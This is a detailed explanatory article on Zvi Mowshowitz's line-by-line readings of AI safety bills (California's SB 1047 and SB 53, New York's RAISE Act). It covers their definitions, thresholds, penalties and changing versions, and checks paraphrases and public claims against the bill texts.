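# Zvi Mowshowitz's practice of reading AI bills before commenting on them

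## What the norm asks, and the bills it was applied to

Zvi Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter that follows artificial intelligence week by week. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, the policy researcher Dean Ball put its output at well over 10,000 words a week. Since early 2024, Mowshowitz has also published readings of proposed AI laws, in which he goes through a bill's text section by section and works out who would have to do what, and what would happen to a company that didn't. He labels these posts RTFB, a blunt abbreviation of "read the bill".

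The label is also an instruction to everyone else. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz tells anyone unsure what that California bill does to "Read. The. Bill." A few months earlier, in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, an article for the magazine Asterisk, he had written that nothing substitutes for the text, and that people are welcome to disagree about a bill so long as they disagree about what is actually in it.

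A commentator who follows the rule reads the bill itself, rather than a press release or a thread about it, before forming a view. When a point depends on the bill's wording, the commentator quotes it so that readers can check whether a paraphrase is slanted. In the Guide, Mowshowitz reproduces long stretches of the bill for this purpose and puts his own paraphrases in square brackets. The commentator reaches a verdict only after this work, but can state it at the start of a post. Mowshowitz's post on New York's RAISE Act opens with his overall opinion and gets to the definitions afterwards. The rule doesn't require neutrality, and he openly supports both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act.

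He has given two reasons for insisting on reading bills first. One is that most people in the SB 1047 argument had never looked closely at legal language before, and so mistook very ordinary features of American law for outrages. The other is that he could not find reliable warnings from others. In *RTFB*, a reading of a model bill from an advocacy group, Mowshowitz (2024) wished for experts who would sort bills into the unconstitutional, the doubtful and the legal but unworkable, preferably with probabilities. He found instead people who raise the alarm about every bill, which doesn't help anyone judge a particular bill without reading it.

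Mowshowitz holds allies to the rule too. In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* (AB 3211 was a separate California watermarking bill), he complained that neither the Los Angeles Times, which endorsed SB 1047, nor The Economist, which opposed it, had bothered with the bill's details.

### The three main bills

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice co-sponsored it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. The bill aimed to make developers of the largest AI models plan against catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological weapon, before releasing those models to the public. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

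Newsom then convened a working group, and Senator Scott Wiener returned in 2025 with a lighter bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Wiener's office said it would write into law the safety commitments the big developers had already made voluntarily, mainly by requiring them to publish their safety frameworks. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). OpenAI had lobbied to loosen the bill; by August 2026 it was asking the state for more regulation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

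New York's RAISE Act is the work of Assembly Member Alex Bores. He said on *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he wanted basic safety protocols for frontier models, the most advanced of their day. The act passed easily, with votes by party in *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's June 2025 post on it, that add up to 119–22 in the Assembly and 58–1 in the Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, subject to chapter amendments.

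Chapter amendments are a New York procedure in which the governor and the legislature agree on changes to a bill, the governor signs the bill as it stands, and the legislature passes the changes afterwards. In June, Mowshowitz quoted a forecast by OpenAI's model o3-pro that gave the RAISE Act a 65% chance of becoming law as passed and a 15% chance of becoming law with chapter amendments, which is what happened. Anyone who uses his reading today is therefore relying on an analysis of the text that the two houses passed in June, before the governor's deal changed it.

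Congress can also override state laws by passing a federal law on the same matter, which is called preemption. In the summer of 2025, a federal budget bill contained a moratorium on state AI regulation that would have threatened both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #123* that the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Despite that margin, the moratorium had come close to passing, by his account, until Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of a compromise over it.

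### Terms that recur in the bills

A *covered model* is an AI model large or costly enough for a bill's duties to apply to its developer. (The RAISE Act uses the term "frontier model".) The cutoff is a *compute threshold*, an amount of computation measured in arithmetic operations, dollars, or both. The final SB 1047 covered new models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that computation cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. So a developer who spent $60 million training a new model from scratch did not have a covered model, however many operations the training used.

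A *derivative model* is an existing model that someone has modified, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new material. If a law firm had spent $50,000 fine-tuning a covered model on its old contracts, the original developer would have stayed responsible for the result under the final SB 1047. If the firm had spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, the firm would have been responsible instead.

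*Critical harm* is the kind of disaster that SB 1047 and the RAISE Act aim to prevent. SB 1047 set the threshold at mass casualties or $500 million in damage, while the RAISE Act as passed set it at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Both bills also limit how the harm can come about. If an AI model carried out a cyberattack on a power grid that caused $600 million in damage and hurt nobody, the damage would have met SB 1047's threshold but not the RAISE Act's.

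Both bills mainly require a developer to write a *safety and security protocol*, or SSP, which explains how it will test for and reduce the risk of critical harm. For instance, a developer might write that a team of chemists will try to get weapon recipes out of the model before each release, and that it will delay the release if they succeed. The developer then has to publish the plan, with redactions, and follow it.

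The final SB 1047 held the plan to a standard of *reasonable care*, the ordinary common-law standard of what a prudent person would do in the circumstances. Mowshowitz borrows an example from a legal reference site, in which Darcy drives at night with her headlights off, twenty miles an hour over the limit, and runs a stop sign. She has not taken reasonable care, and if she hits someone she will probably have to pay. The standard doesn't require anyone to prove that an accident is impossible. Mowshowitz acknowledges that it leaves a good deal to judges and juries, who decide after the fact what "reasonable" meant.

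*Injunctive relief* is a court order to do or stop doing something, as distinct from a fine. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gives the example of a court ordering a developer to repair an egregious vulnerability before distributing the model further. Orders and fines differ mostly in timing. Under the final SB 1047, the heavy fines applied only once harm had happened or was imminent, whereas a court could issue an order earlier.

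### The readings in order

The series begins in February 2024 with Mowshowitz's *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. He had not yet settled on the label, and instead wrote RTFC, "Read the Card", adding "or here the bill". Card players say this to someone arguing about what a card does. Under the heading "Close Reading of the Bill", he went through the sections in order, from the one that names the act to the boilerplate at the end, and wrote a short note on each. He was puzzled in several of the notes, and at one point allowed that he might be misunderstanding the text. He concluded that the bill was a good-faith effort and probably helpful, but worried that developers could ignore it if they wanted to. Dean Ball had read the same bill as an effective ban on new open-source models, and Mowshowitz wrote that "at least one of myself and Dean Ball is extremely mistaken."

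On 10 April 2024, Mowshowitz published his reading of a model bill, a draft that an outside group writes in the hope that legislators will take it up. This one, by the Center for AI Policy, would have created a federal agency with the power to grant or refuse permits for training and deploying advanced AI systems. The post was the first with RTFB in its title. It is more exact than its predecessor because Mowshowitz puts the section number before every comment, such as (8b2) for the training permit, so readers can check his comments against the draft. He skipped what he took to be standard boilerplate, such as the rulemaking procedures, but said he didn't know enough about such statutes to be sure it was standard, and asked readers to tell him what he had missed. For two of the skipped sections he relied on a summary by Google's model Gemini. So he did not read the whole bill, which matters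 because an agency's power can depend on those procedures.

By the end of April, people were arguing loudly about SB 1047. In *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, published on 2 May, Mowshowitz (2024) collected every objection he had seen and checked each one against the bill's text, instead of starting at section 1 and commenting as he went. The Asterisk article is a condensed version of this post.

Mowshowitz's second reading changed his mind about at least one thing. In February he had found the derivative-model clause reassuring, because he took it to mean that whoever builds on an existing model is fine. By May he was calling the definition of a derivative model the most serious flaw in the bill, since a company could take a modest model, add unlimited training of its own, and leave the original developer responsible for the result. He proposed a cut-off at 25% of the original training computation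 or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. He had already read the clause in February, which shows that a single careful reading can miss a serious flaw in a bill, even when the reader is looking for loopholes, as he was.

Later in May, Mowshowitz changed the instruction to "Read the Report (RTFR)" for a report on AI policy, which a bipartisan group of senators around Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had published after nine forums with experts. Because a report creates no duties, he looks at what the senators ask for and how firmly. They want at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation, and he notes that they attached no budget showing how much would go where. On many other matters they only "encourage" somebody to "consider" something, and he loses patience with this well before the end of the report. He also tried to look up the pending bills they endorsed. He skimmed one, and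 Congress's website had no text for another.

The Guide to SB 1047 followed on 20 August 2024, days after the bill's last major round of amendments, many of them along lines that the AI developer Anthropic had suggested. It is the fullest reading in the series. Mowshowitz went through the whole bill again and wrote a summary that he admits is "a bit lossy", an even shorter one, and a long version that includes the statutory text. He then answered some thirty objections. He wrote with Governor Newsom in mind, and *AI #78*, his weekly post from the same days, says that the whole debate mattered only so far as it influenced Newsom. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Mowshowitz treated the veto message as he would a bill. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* quotes the message in full, with his comments throughout.

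Mowshowitz's June 2025 reading of the RAISE Act is short by comparison. The act consists mostly of definitions, and he says he had analysed similar ones before, so much of the work was finding where New York's differed from California's. With o3-pro's help, he also estimated that the act would cover about six American developers of frontier models by 2029, plus perhaps six more that would qualify by making expensive smaller copies of such models.

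### SB 53

Mowshowitz appears never to have published a section-by-section reading of SB 53, a conspicuous gap because it is the only one of the three bills that became law in the form the legislature passed. He wrote a good deal about the fight over the bill instead.

In *OpenAI #14*, a September 2025 post, Mowshowitz criticizes a letter in which OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He answers that anyone who reads the Code and SB 53 will see that the Code is not a substitute for SB 53. He may well be right, but he doesn't compare the two texts himself, and for the details he refers readers to line-by-line comments by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher.

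The same post contains the kind of slip that RTFB posts are meant to catch. Mowshowitz writes that SB 53 covers a company only once it has spent $500 million on training compute. The bill's $500 million threshold is for annual revenue, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out. A developer with $2 billion in revenue that spent $150 million on training a frontier model would face the law's main duties, but a reader who relied on his sentence would think it exempt.

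Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, from October 2025, contains a close reading of a subpoena rather than a bill. OpenAI had served the subpoena on Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small organisation that had campaigned for SB 53. Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied that it was a routine step in the company's litigation with Elon Musk, and that OpenAI had not opposed the bill. Kwon also published the subpoena's nine requests for documents, and Mowshowitz went through them one at a time, with help from GPT-5. He found the request about Musk's donations to Encode fair enough, but thought the seventh request, for all documents and communications concerning SB 53, was indefensible.

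## How to read an AI bill line by line

The Guide to SB 1047 is the clearest model of the procedure because Mowshowitz shows his working in it. He finds the current text, skips the preamble and reads the definitions. Then he works out whom the bill covers, what they have to do, who can punish them and when, and who could change the thresholds later. He also compares all of this with existing law, a step that appears early in the Guide but can only be done after the others.

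### Getting the right text

The legislation tracker LegiScan's *Bill Texts* page lists twelve versions of SB 1047: the one Wiener introduced in February 2024, ten amended ones, and the enrolled bill, which is the final text passed by both houses. Mowshowitz published the Guide on 20 August, one day after the ninth amended version and two days before the tenth, so readers should check it against the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The differences are mostly small. For example, in the Guide the Speaker of the Assembly can appoint anyone to two seats on the bill's advisory board, but the enrolled bill requires those two members to be academics with expertise in AI.

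California prints an amended bill with the deleted words struck through. The strikethrough disappeared when Mowshowitz copied the text, so he had to remove the deleted words by hand, and he asked readers to tell him if he had missed any. He had missed some, and as a result one sentence he quoted requires a developer that changes its safety plan to send the new version to the Frontier Model Division within 10 business days and also within 30 days. The same round of amendments abolished that agency and deleted the 10-day deadline. The enrolled bill requires the developer to send the new version only to the Attorney General, within 30 days.

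### Preamble and definitions

Sections 1 and 2 contain the act's name and the legislature's findings. Mowshowitz says they don't matter, which is nearly right because they create no duties. But the findings take only two minutes to read, and they can still matter in court. Section 7 of the enrolled bill requires courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes, and the findings are an obvious place for a judge to look for those purposes.

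The definitions deserve much more time. Section 22603(a)(2) requires a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which section 22602(k) defines as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping the models and derivatives that the developer controls. The developer doesn't have to be able to stop copies of a published model that strangers are running on their own machines, though without the definition, "full shutdown" sounds like it covers every copy in the world.

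A definition can also be looser than the duty that uses it. Mowshowitz points out that a document in which Meta promised only to laugh at safety would meet the bill's definition of an SSP, as long as the document also required Meta to follow it. It would still lack the contents that the bill's next section requires. A reader therefore has to check each definition against the clauses that use the term.

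### Who is covered, and who can change that

SB 1047 imposes duties on companies that rent out very large computing clusters, as well as on developers of covered models. Section 22604 requires these companies to identify any customer who buys enough computation to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work.

From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operations thresholds by regulation, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models, but not the dollar thresholds, which rise only with inflation. Mowshowitz concludes that the agency could raise the operations thresholds but not lower them. The bill doesn't forbid lowering them. His conclusion depends on a forecast that by 2027 anyone spending $100 million would be buying more than 10^26 operations, so a lower threshold would cover no additional developers. If computation had stayed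 expensive, a lab might have spent $120 million on 8 × 10^25 operations, and a lower threshold would then have covered it. The forecast was sensible, but a reader should notice when a conclusion depends on expected prices as well as the bill's wording.

### Listing the duties

Section 22603 sorts a developer's duties by when they apply. Subdivision (a) applies before training starts. Subdivision (b) applies before release and requires the developer to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, put safeguards in place, and take reasonable care that people can trace the model's actions back to it. Later subdivisions add yearly duties, including an outside audit from 2026 and a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The verbs also matter, since a developer "shall" report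 a safety incident within 72 hours but only "shall consider" guidance from federal standards bodies, a duty Mowshowitz rightly treats as weak.

Subdivision (a) is about 600 words long. Mowshowitz quotes it in full, rewrites it as a plain list, shortens the list, and then condenses it to a few lines. He ends with two sentences: the developer has to lay out reasonable safety procedures in advance, and later has to implement them. Here is what happens to five of the duties along the way.

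| Bill text | Plain list | Short list | Two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity suited to the risks, including from sophisticated attackers | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity, as part of the SSP | Only "safety procedures" |
| Tests of the model and its derivatives, with a detailed account of how they deal with later modifications | Kept, a line for each point | A testing procedure with verifiable outcomes | Only "safety procedures" |
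| Senior staff responsible for compliance | Kept | Gone | Gone |
| An unredacted copy of the SSP, kept for as long as the model is in use plus five years | An up-to-date copy in the records | Gone | Gone |
| Reasonable care to take other appropriate measures against critical harm | Kept | Kept, in a few words | Gone |

The plain list mostly leaves out details, but some of them are expensive to comply with. Defending a model against a foreign intelligence service, for example, costs far more than ordinary cybersecurity. Mowshowitz's short list also changes the structure by folding cybersecurity and the ability to shut down, which are separate duties in the bill, into the SSP.

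More importantly, the two sentences omit the bill's requirement that a developer take reasonable care beyond the plan. A reader who has seen only those sentences would think that a developer is safe once it has written and followed a reasonable plan. Under section 22606(b), the quality of the plan and the developer's record of following it are "relevant but not conclusive" when a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care. Because Mowshowitz prints all the stages in order, a reader who doubts one can go back to the one before.

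### Penalties and existing law

Under section 22606, the Attorney General can sue. The main civil penalty for a developer's first violation is at most 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to at most 30% for a later violation. The court can impose this penalty only if the violation causes death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or poses an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The court can also issue injunctions and award damages, including punitive damages.

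The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the state's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A lab whose carelessness led to a disaster would therefore have faced lawsuits even without the bill. Mowshowitz finds that the bill mainly adds published plans, test results and audits, which would help a court decide whether a lab had been careless. It also adds protection for whistleblowers and a clear right for the Attorney General to sue.

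### Three firms under the August 2024 text

Suppose a firm trains a model from scratch for $20 million. The model doesn't meet the $100 million test, so the firm has no covered model and none of the duties in section 22603. The Guide mentions that some whistleblower protections apply even to firms like this one. As section 22607 is worded, that is true only if the firm is also a contractor or subcontractor for a developer that has a covered model.

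A second firm spends $4 million fine-tuning somebody else's covered model. Mowshowitz says the original developer remains responsible because the firm spent less than $10 million. The legislature surely meant this, but the clause doesn't quite achieve it. Section 22602(f)(3) counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" *exceeds* $10 million. Read literally, this excludes every fine-tune that cost $10 million or less, including this one and the law firm's $50,000 one described earlier. The wording appears in both the California Legislature's version of 22 August and the enrolled bill. A court would probably have followed the evident intention, particularly given the instruction to construe the act liberally. The Guide doesn't quote the clause, so someone who read only that summary wouldn't learn of the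 problem.

Finally, suppose a lab spends $200 million training a model. If the training took more than 10^26 operations, the bill covers the model and all the duties apply. The maximum penalty is $20 million (10% of the training cost) for a first violation and $60 million (30%) for a later one, and the Attorney General can seek it only after harm or an imminent risk of harm. These figures don't limit damages, which could be far larger after a catastrophe.

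### The RAISE Act in June 2025

The same steps go faster with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which is five pages long. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. The term also covers a smaller model made by knowledge distillation from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Knowledge distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one, or on the larger one's output, until it has similar abilities.

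The duties, however, fall only on a "large developer", defined as a company that has trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training such models. A startup whose only frontier model is a $6 million distillation has no duties. Mowshowitz reports this definition correctly, but he didn't apply it in the forecast he made with o3-pro, of six big labs plus six distillers, so fewer than twelve companies would probably have had duties.

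A large developer must publish and implement an SSP before deploying a frontier model, whereas SB 1047 required one before training. It must not deploy a model if deployment would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it must report a safety incident within 72 hours. The Attorney General can seek injunctive relief and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. No agency can change the thresholds.

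For the lab with the $200 million model, the maximum fines are half those under SB 1047, but New York's Attorney General could seek fines before any harm occurs.

### How the reading expired

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the chapter amendment that followed the governor's signature, repeals and replaces the whole article that Mowshowitz had read.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended |
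|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or a distillation costing over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning; no cost test |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million training frontier models | Developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates |
| Size of harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident |
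| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk is gone, and so is the clause on injunctive relief. The SSP has become a "frontier AI framework". A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and collects regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally.

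Under the June bill, the lab with the $200 million model would have been a large developer and could have faced a $10 million fine, even if it and its affiliates had only $40 million in revenue. Under the amended act, a lab with that revenue must still publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a framework, and the fines in the table apply only to developers above the revenue line. The June bill didn't cover a company with $600 million in revenue that trained a model past 10^26 operations for $80 million, but the amended act does. Someone using Mowshowitz's post today would get both companies wrong, although the post was a fair guide to these points when he wrote it.

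### Errors of version

Readers of the same bill can also be looking at different versions of it. In the comments on the RAISE post, one reader asked where Mowshowitz had found the $5 million floor for distilled models, because it wasn't in the reader's copy. Another suggested that he meant a $5 million figure in the definition of "large developer". A third comment explained that the legislature had reprinted the bill as version B, but the download link on the Senate's website still led to an earlier version.

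Mowshowitz's quotations match the official print of version B, the text that passed. The reader who asked about the floor had an earlier print, most likely version A. The $5 million figure in the definition of "large developer" is in the New York State Senate's original print from March 2025 but not in version B. The March print also required yearly independent audits and set a first fine at up to 5% of a developer's total compute cost for frontier models, and later fines at up to 15%. For a developer that had spent $2 billion on that compute, a first fine could have reached $100 million under the March text, against $10 million under version B.

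Another commenter regretted that the legislature had cut the bill's whistleblower protections between version A, dated 3 June, and version B, dated 9 June. The official texts confirm the cut. The March print has a section on employees, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for each employee a developer retaliates against. Neither the Senate's version B nor the matching print, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has any such protections. The commenter is the only source for the claim that they lasted until version A. Mowshowitz's post doesn't mention the cut, and reading version B line by line could not have revealed it, because a reader has to compare versions to find out what legislators have removed.

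### Errors of paraphrase

Having the right text open doesn't prevent mistakes in summarizing it. In the RAISE post, Mowshowitz quotes the definition of critical harm, then summarizes it as requiring an autonomous act, or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a crime. Under the quoted text, an act that doesn't involve such a weapon must be *both* autonomous and of a kind that would be a serious crime if a human did it. A $2 billion fraud in which a swindler directed the model at every step would therefore count under his summary but not under the bill. He supports the bill and wants to show how narrow it is, so the mistake works against his own argument and looks like haste. He would have caught it by copying out every "and" and "or" in the definition before paraphrasing it.

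Mowshowitz's summary of "safety incident" in the Guide makes SB 1047 sound narrower than it was. He writes that an incident has to be the developer's fault, through a failure to take reasonable care. The bill's definition has no such condition and covers any incident that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm in one of four ways. He also omits one of the four, the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. If foreign spies stole a model from a lab with excellent security, the lab would have had nothing to report under his version, but the bill gave it 72 hours to tell the Attorney General. He may have been thinking of the definition of critical harm, which does exclude harms that the developer's own activities didn't cause or materially enable. But a developer can cause harm without being careless.

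The Guide's shortest summary has a similar problem with fines. In that summary, the Attorney General can fine a developer only if its violation leads to critical harm. Under section 22606(a)(1), which Mowshowitz quotes in full further down, a much smaller harm is enough. If a lab neglected the required security and its model was stolen, the theft alone could have exposed the lab to the 10% penalty, even if nobody was hurt.

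Mowshowitz takes "deploy" in the RAISE Act to mean giving outsiders access to a model. That was wrong for the bill he was explaining, which also covered a developer's own use, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. Under that text, a lab would have needed an SSP before using a new model in its own accounts department. The chapter amendment later narrowed "deploy" to giving third parties access, so his reading is correct for the amended act.

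## How to check a claim about a bill against its text

A reader who has worked through a bill can test other people's claims about it. In the Guide to SB 1047, Mowshowitz does this for thirty complaints and labels each one. He writes "False Claim" where the bill doesn't do what its critics say, and "Moot Claim" where an amendment removed the provision they disliked. An "Objection" is a real argument against the bill, which he answers on its merits. He uses "Not Really an Objection" for remarks unrelated to the bill's contents, such as the claim that its supporters have bad motives.

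Nine of the thirty are false claims, three are moot in some way, fifteen are objections and three are not objections. Mowshowitz complains in the same post that many of the loudest objections were "hallucinations or fabrications", but he treats half of his list as real arguments.

Claims with different labels need different kinds of evidence. Quoting a clause can refute a false claim, but the bill's text can't show whether yearly audits would cost too much. On audit costs, Mowshowitz cites a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for under $500,000. Some claims have to be checked against both the bill and outside sources. House Democrats claimed that SB 1047 would make developers follow federal testing guidance that didn't exist yet. The bill's sponsors replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the guidance wouldn't be mandatory, and that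 NIST, the federal standards institute, had published it in July 2024. The bill's text settles the first point, because it only required developers to "consider" such guidance. The second has to be checked against what NIST had published.

Mowshowitz uses the label "False Claim" too freely. He applies it to the claim that startups would leave California, which is a forecast, and to the claim that the bill deals with "imaginary" risks, which is a judgment about AI. He also applies it to the worry that several fine-tuners could split up their work to stay under the threshold, although he calls that worry reasonable and answers it only by predicting that courts would recognize the evasion. All three belong under "Objection", because "False Claim" is more useful if it is kept for claims that the bill's wording contradicts.

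### The version in force when someone spoke

The Guide tests every claim against the August 2024 text, but people made many of those claims about earlier versions. If the Guide calls a claim moot, readers can stop worrying about it, but they still don't know whether it was right when it was made. To judge that, they have to find out when the person made the claim and read the version of the bill that was current then.

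Critics said that officials could set the threshold for derivative models as low as they liked. Mowshowitz marks this claim "Moot or False" without deciding which. "Moot" is the fair label, because anyone who complained in July about the lack of a fixed floor had a point, and the August amendments then added the permanent $10 million floor for fine-tuning.

Some criticisms of the bill are easy to date. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, wrote to Senator Wiener on 2 August that the bill "as currently drafted" would not achieve its goals (a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024)). Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, sent him her own criticisms on 7 August, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Wiener replied on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), calling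 several of her claims factually inaccurate. The amended text appeared eight days later, so it would be unfair to judge her letter or his reply against the Guide.

### Four claims about SB 1047

Section 22602(e) of the August text fixes the bill's dollar figures except for inflation, so officials could not lower the $100 million threshold to bring in smaller companies. Many people believed they could. Mowshowitz doesn't attribute the claim to anyone in particular, but he had heard of an informal survey in which only about 25% of people were confident that it couldn't happen. The worry would have been fair earlier in the year, because the bill began with an operations threshold and no dollar figure. By Mowshowitz's account, the sponsors switched to $100 million partly because critics didn't trust a regulator to adjust the threshold.

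Advocates of open models, which anyone can download and run, said that the shutdown duty amounted to a ban, since no developer can switch off copies on other people's computers. This claim is false too, because section 22602(k) of the August text limits the duty to what the developer controls. The February text referred more loosely to copies in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which an anxious reader could have taken to mean anyone, not just the developer. The narrower wording probably predates August, since Mowshowitz doesn't list it among that month's changes.

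A weaker claim about open models is consistent with the bill's text. In June, a16z published an open letter saying that the bill would "stifle" open-source AI (Fortune, 2024). A developer that can't recall a model after releasing it might well find it harder to show reasonable care, and might decide not to release it. Mowshowitz accepts that this could happen, but he thinks it would happen only where an open release was unusually dangerous, and that the developer should then hold back. People can disagree with him about that without misreading the bill.

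The third claim concerns "reasonable assurance", the standard that SB 1047 used before the August amendments replaced it with reasonable care. Critics said it meant that developers had to prove their models safe. In *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, a16z said that developers would have to certify, before training, that a model would not provide "hazardous capabilities". Mowshowitz calls the claim "Moot and False". It is certainly moot, but for "false" he relies on his own statement of what the standard means, and quotes neither the old clause nor a court. The ordinary meaning of the words supports him, since an engineer who gives reasonable assurance that a bridge is sound hasn't promised that it will survive every earthquake. But he also describes reasonable care as "a more relaxed standard", so the critics were right that the earlier bill required more than ordinary care.

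The most alarming claim came from Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups. It wrote in June 2024 that a perjury penalty would mean prison for developers "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software, according to Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024). The bill at the time would have required developers to submit their safety plans under penalty of perjury. However, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that perjury in California requires a wilful false statement. A lab that tested its model honestly, reported no dangerous abilities, and later found one it had missed would not have committed perjury, but an executive who signed the same report knowing that test results contradicted it could have been prosecuted.

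Y Combinator's claim was therefore false when it was made, and it became moot when the August amendments removed the perjury clause. The narrower claim from a16z was that "misrepresenting" a model's capabilities to the regulator could mean jail. That was right about deliberate lies, though a listener could easily have taken it to include honest mistakes. Checking the jail claim therefore requires each speaker's exact words as well as the bill's.

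Tracing a claim to its original source also helps. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely describes a chain of endorsements from August 2024. Representative Nancy Pelosi cited the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several House members when she explained her opposition to SB 1047, although both Li and the members had made false claims about the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi's and the members' opposition in its own letter. Someone who counted these as separate authorities would have overestimated the evidence, because citing someone else's opposition adds no information about what the bill requires.

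### The "eviction notice" in New York

Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called the RAISE Act "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz answered that "exactly zero" of them would have to do anything.

Under the text that passed in June 2025, the duties fall only on the act's "large developers" and on anyone who buys the full intellectual property rights from one. A startup that spends $3 million adapting somebody else's model has nothing to file. Mowshowitz doesn't check the 9,000 companies, which he would need to do to confirm that exactly zero of them have duties. But the companies that he and o3-pro expected to train frontier models by 2029 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and perhaps Amazon or Apple, and none of those is a New York startup. His answer of zero is very probably right, and the January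 remark is badly misleading about who has duties.

Mowshowitz goes too far when he adds that the bill would have "zero impact" on everyone else. If a large developer delayed or withheld a model because of the bill, startups that had planned to build on it would suffer, even with no duties of their own. He acknowledges this indirect effect in the Guide to SB 1047 and points out that it would hit startups everywhere, because a model can't be open in Texas and closed in California. The same is true of this bill, so a startup couldn't avoid the effect by moving to New Jersey.

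His answer may also become outdated, because the amended act has no cost test. As computation gets cheaper, a well-funded startup could pass 10^26 operations and have to publish a short report on each new model, though that would still be much less severe than being forced out.

### OpenAI's letter and SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The enacted text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The law applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning they do themselves. "Large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties.

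A large frontier developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework explains, among other things, how the company tests for catastrophic risk, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't set a safety standard that the framework must meet. If the company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

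Every frontier developer, large or not, has to publish a basic report with each new model that covers things like its intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk. The definition of an incident is narrow enough to exclude the theft of a model if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature.

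Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the Assembly. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he never mentions the bill by name. His main request, described earlier, is that California count signing the European Union's Code of Practice or a federal safety agreement as compliance. He also asks the state to spare smaller developers and warns against creating an AI equivalent of the California Environmental Quality Act, a law notorious for slowing building projects.

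Mowshowitz objects that signing the Code would be enough under this proposal, even if the company then ignored it. Lehane's wording supports this reading, since developers would count as compliant "when they sign onto" the Code. California would also have had to consider a lab compliant if it had signed a testing agreement with a federal agency but published no framework. Mowshowitz also calls the proposal "very close to saying California should have no AI safety regulations at all". That is fair for developers willing to sign either kind of document, but a developer that signed neither would still have had to follow the state's rules.

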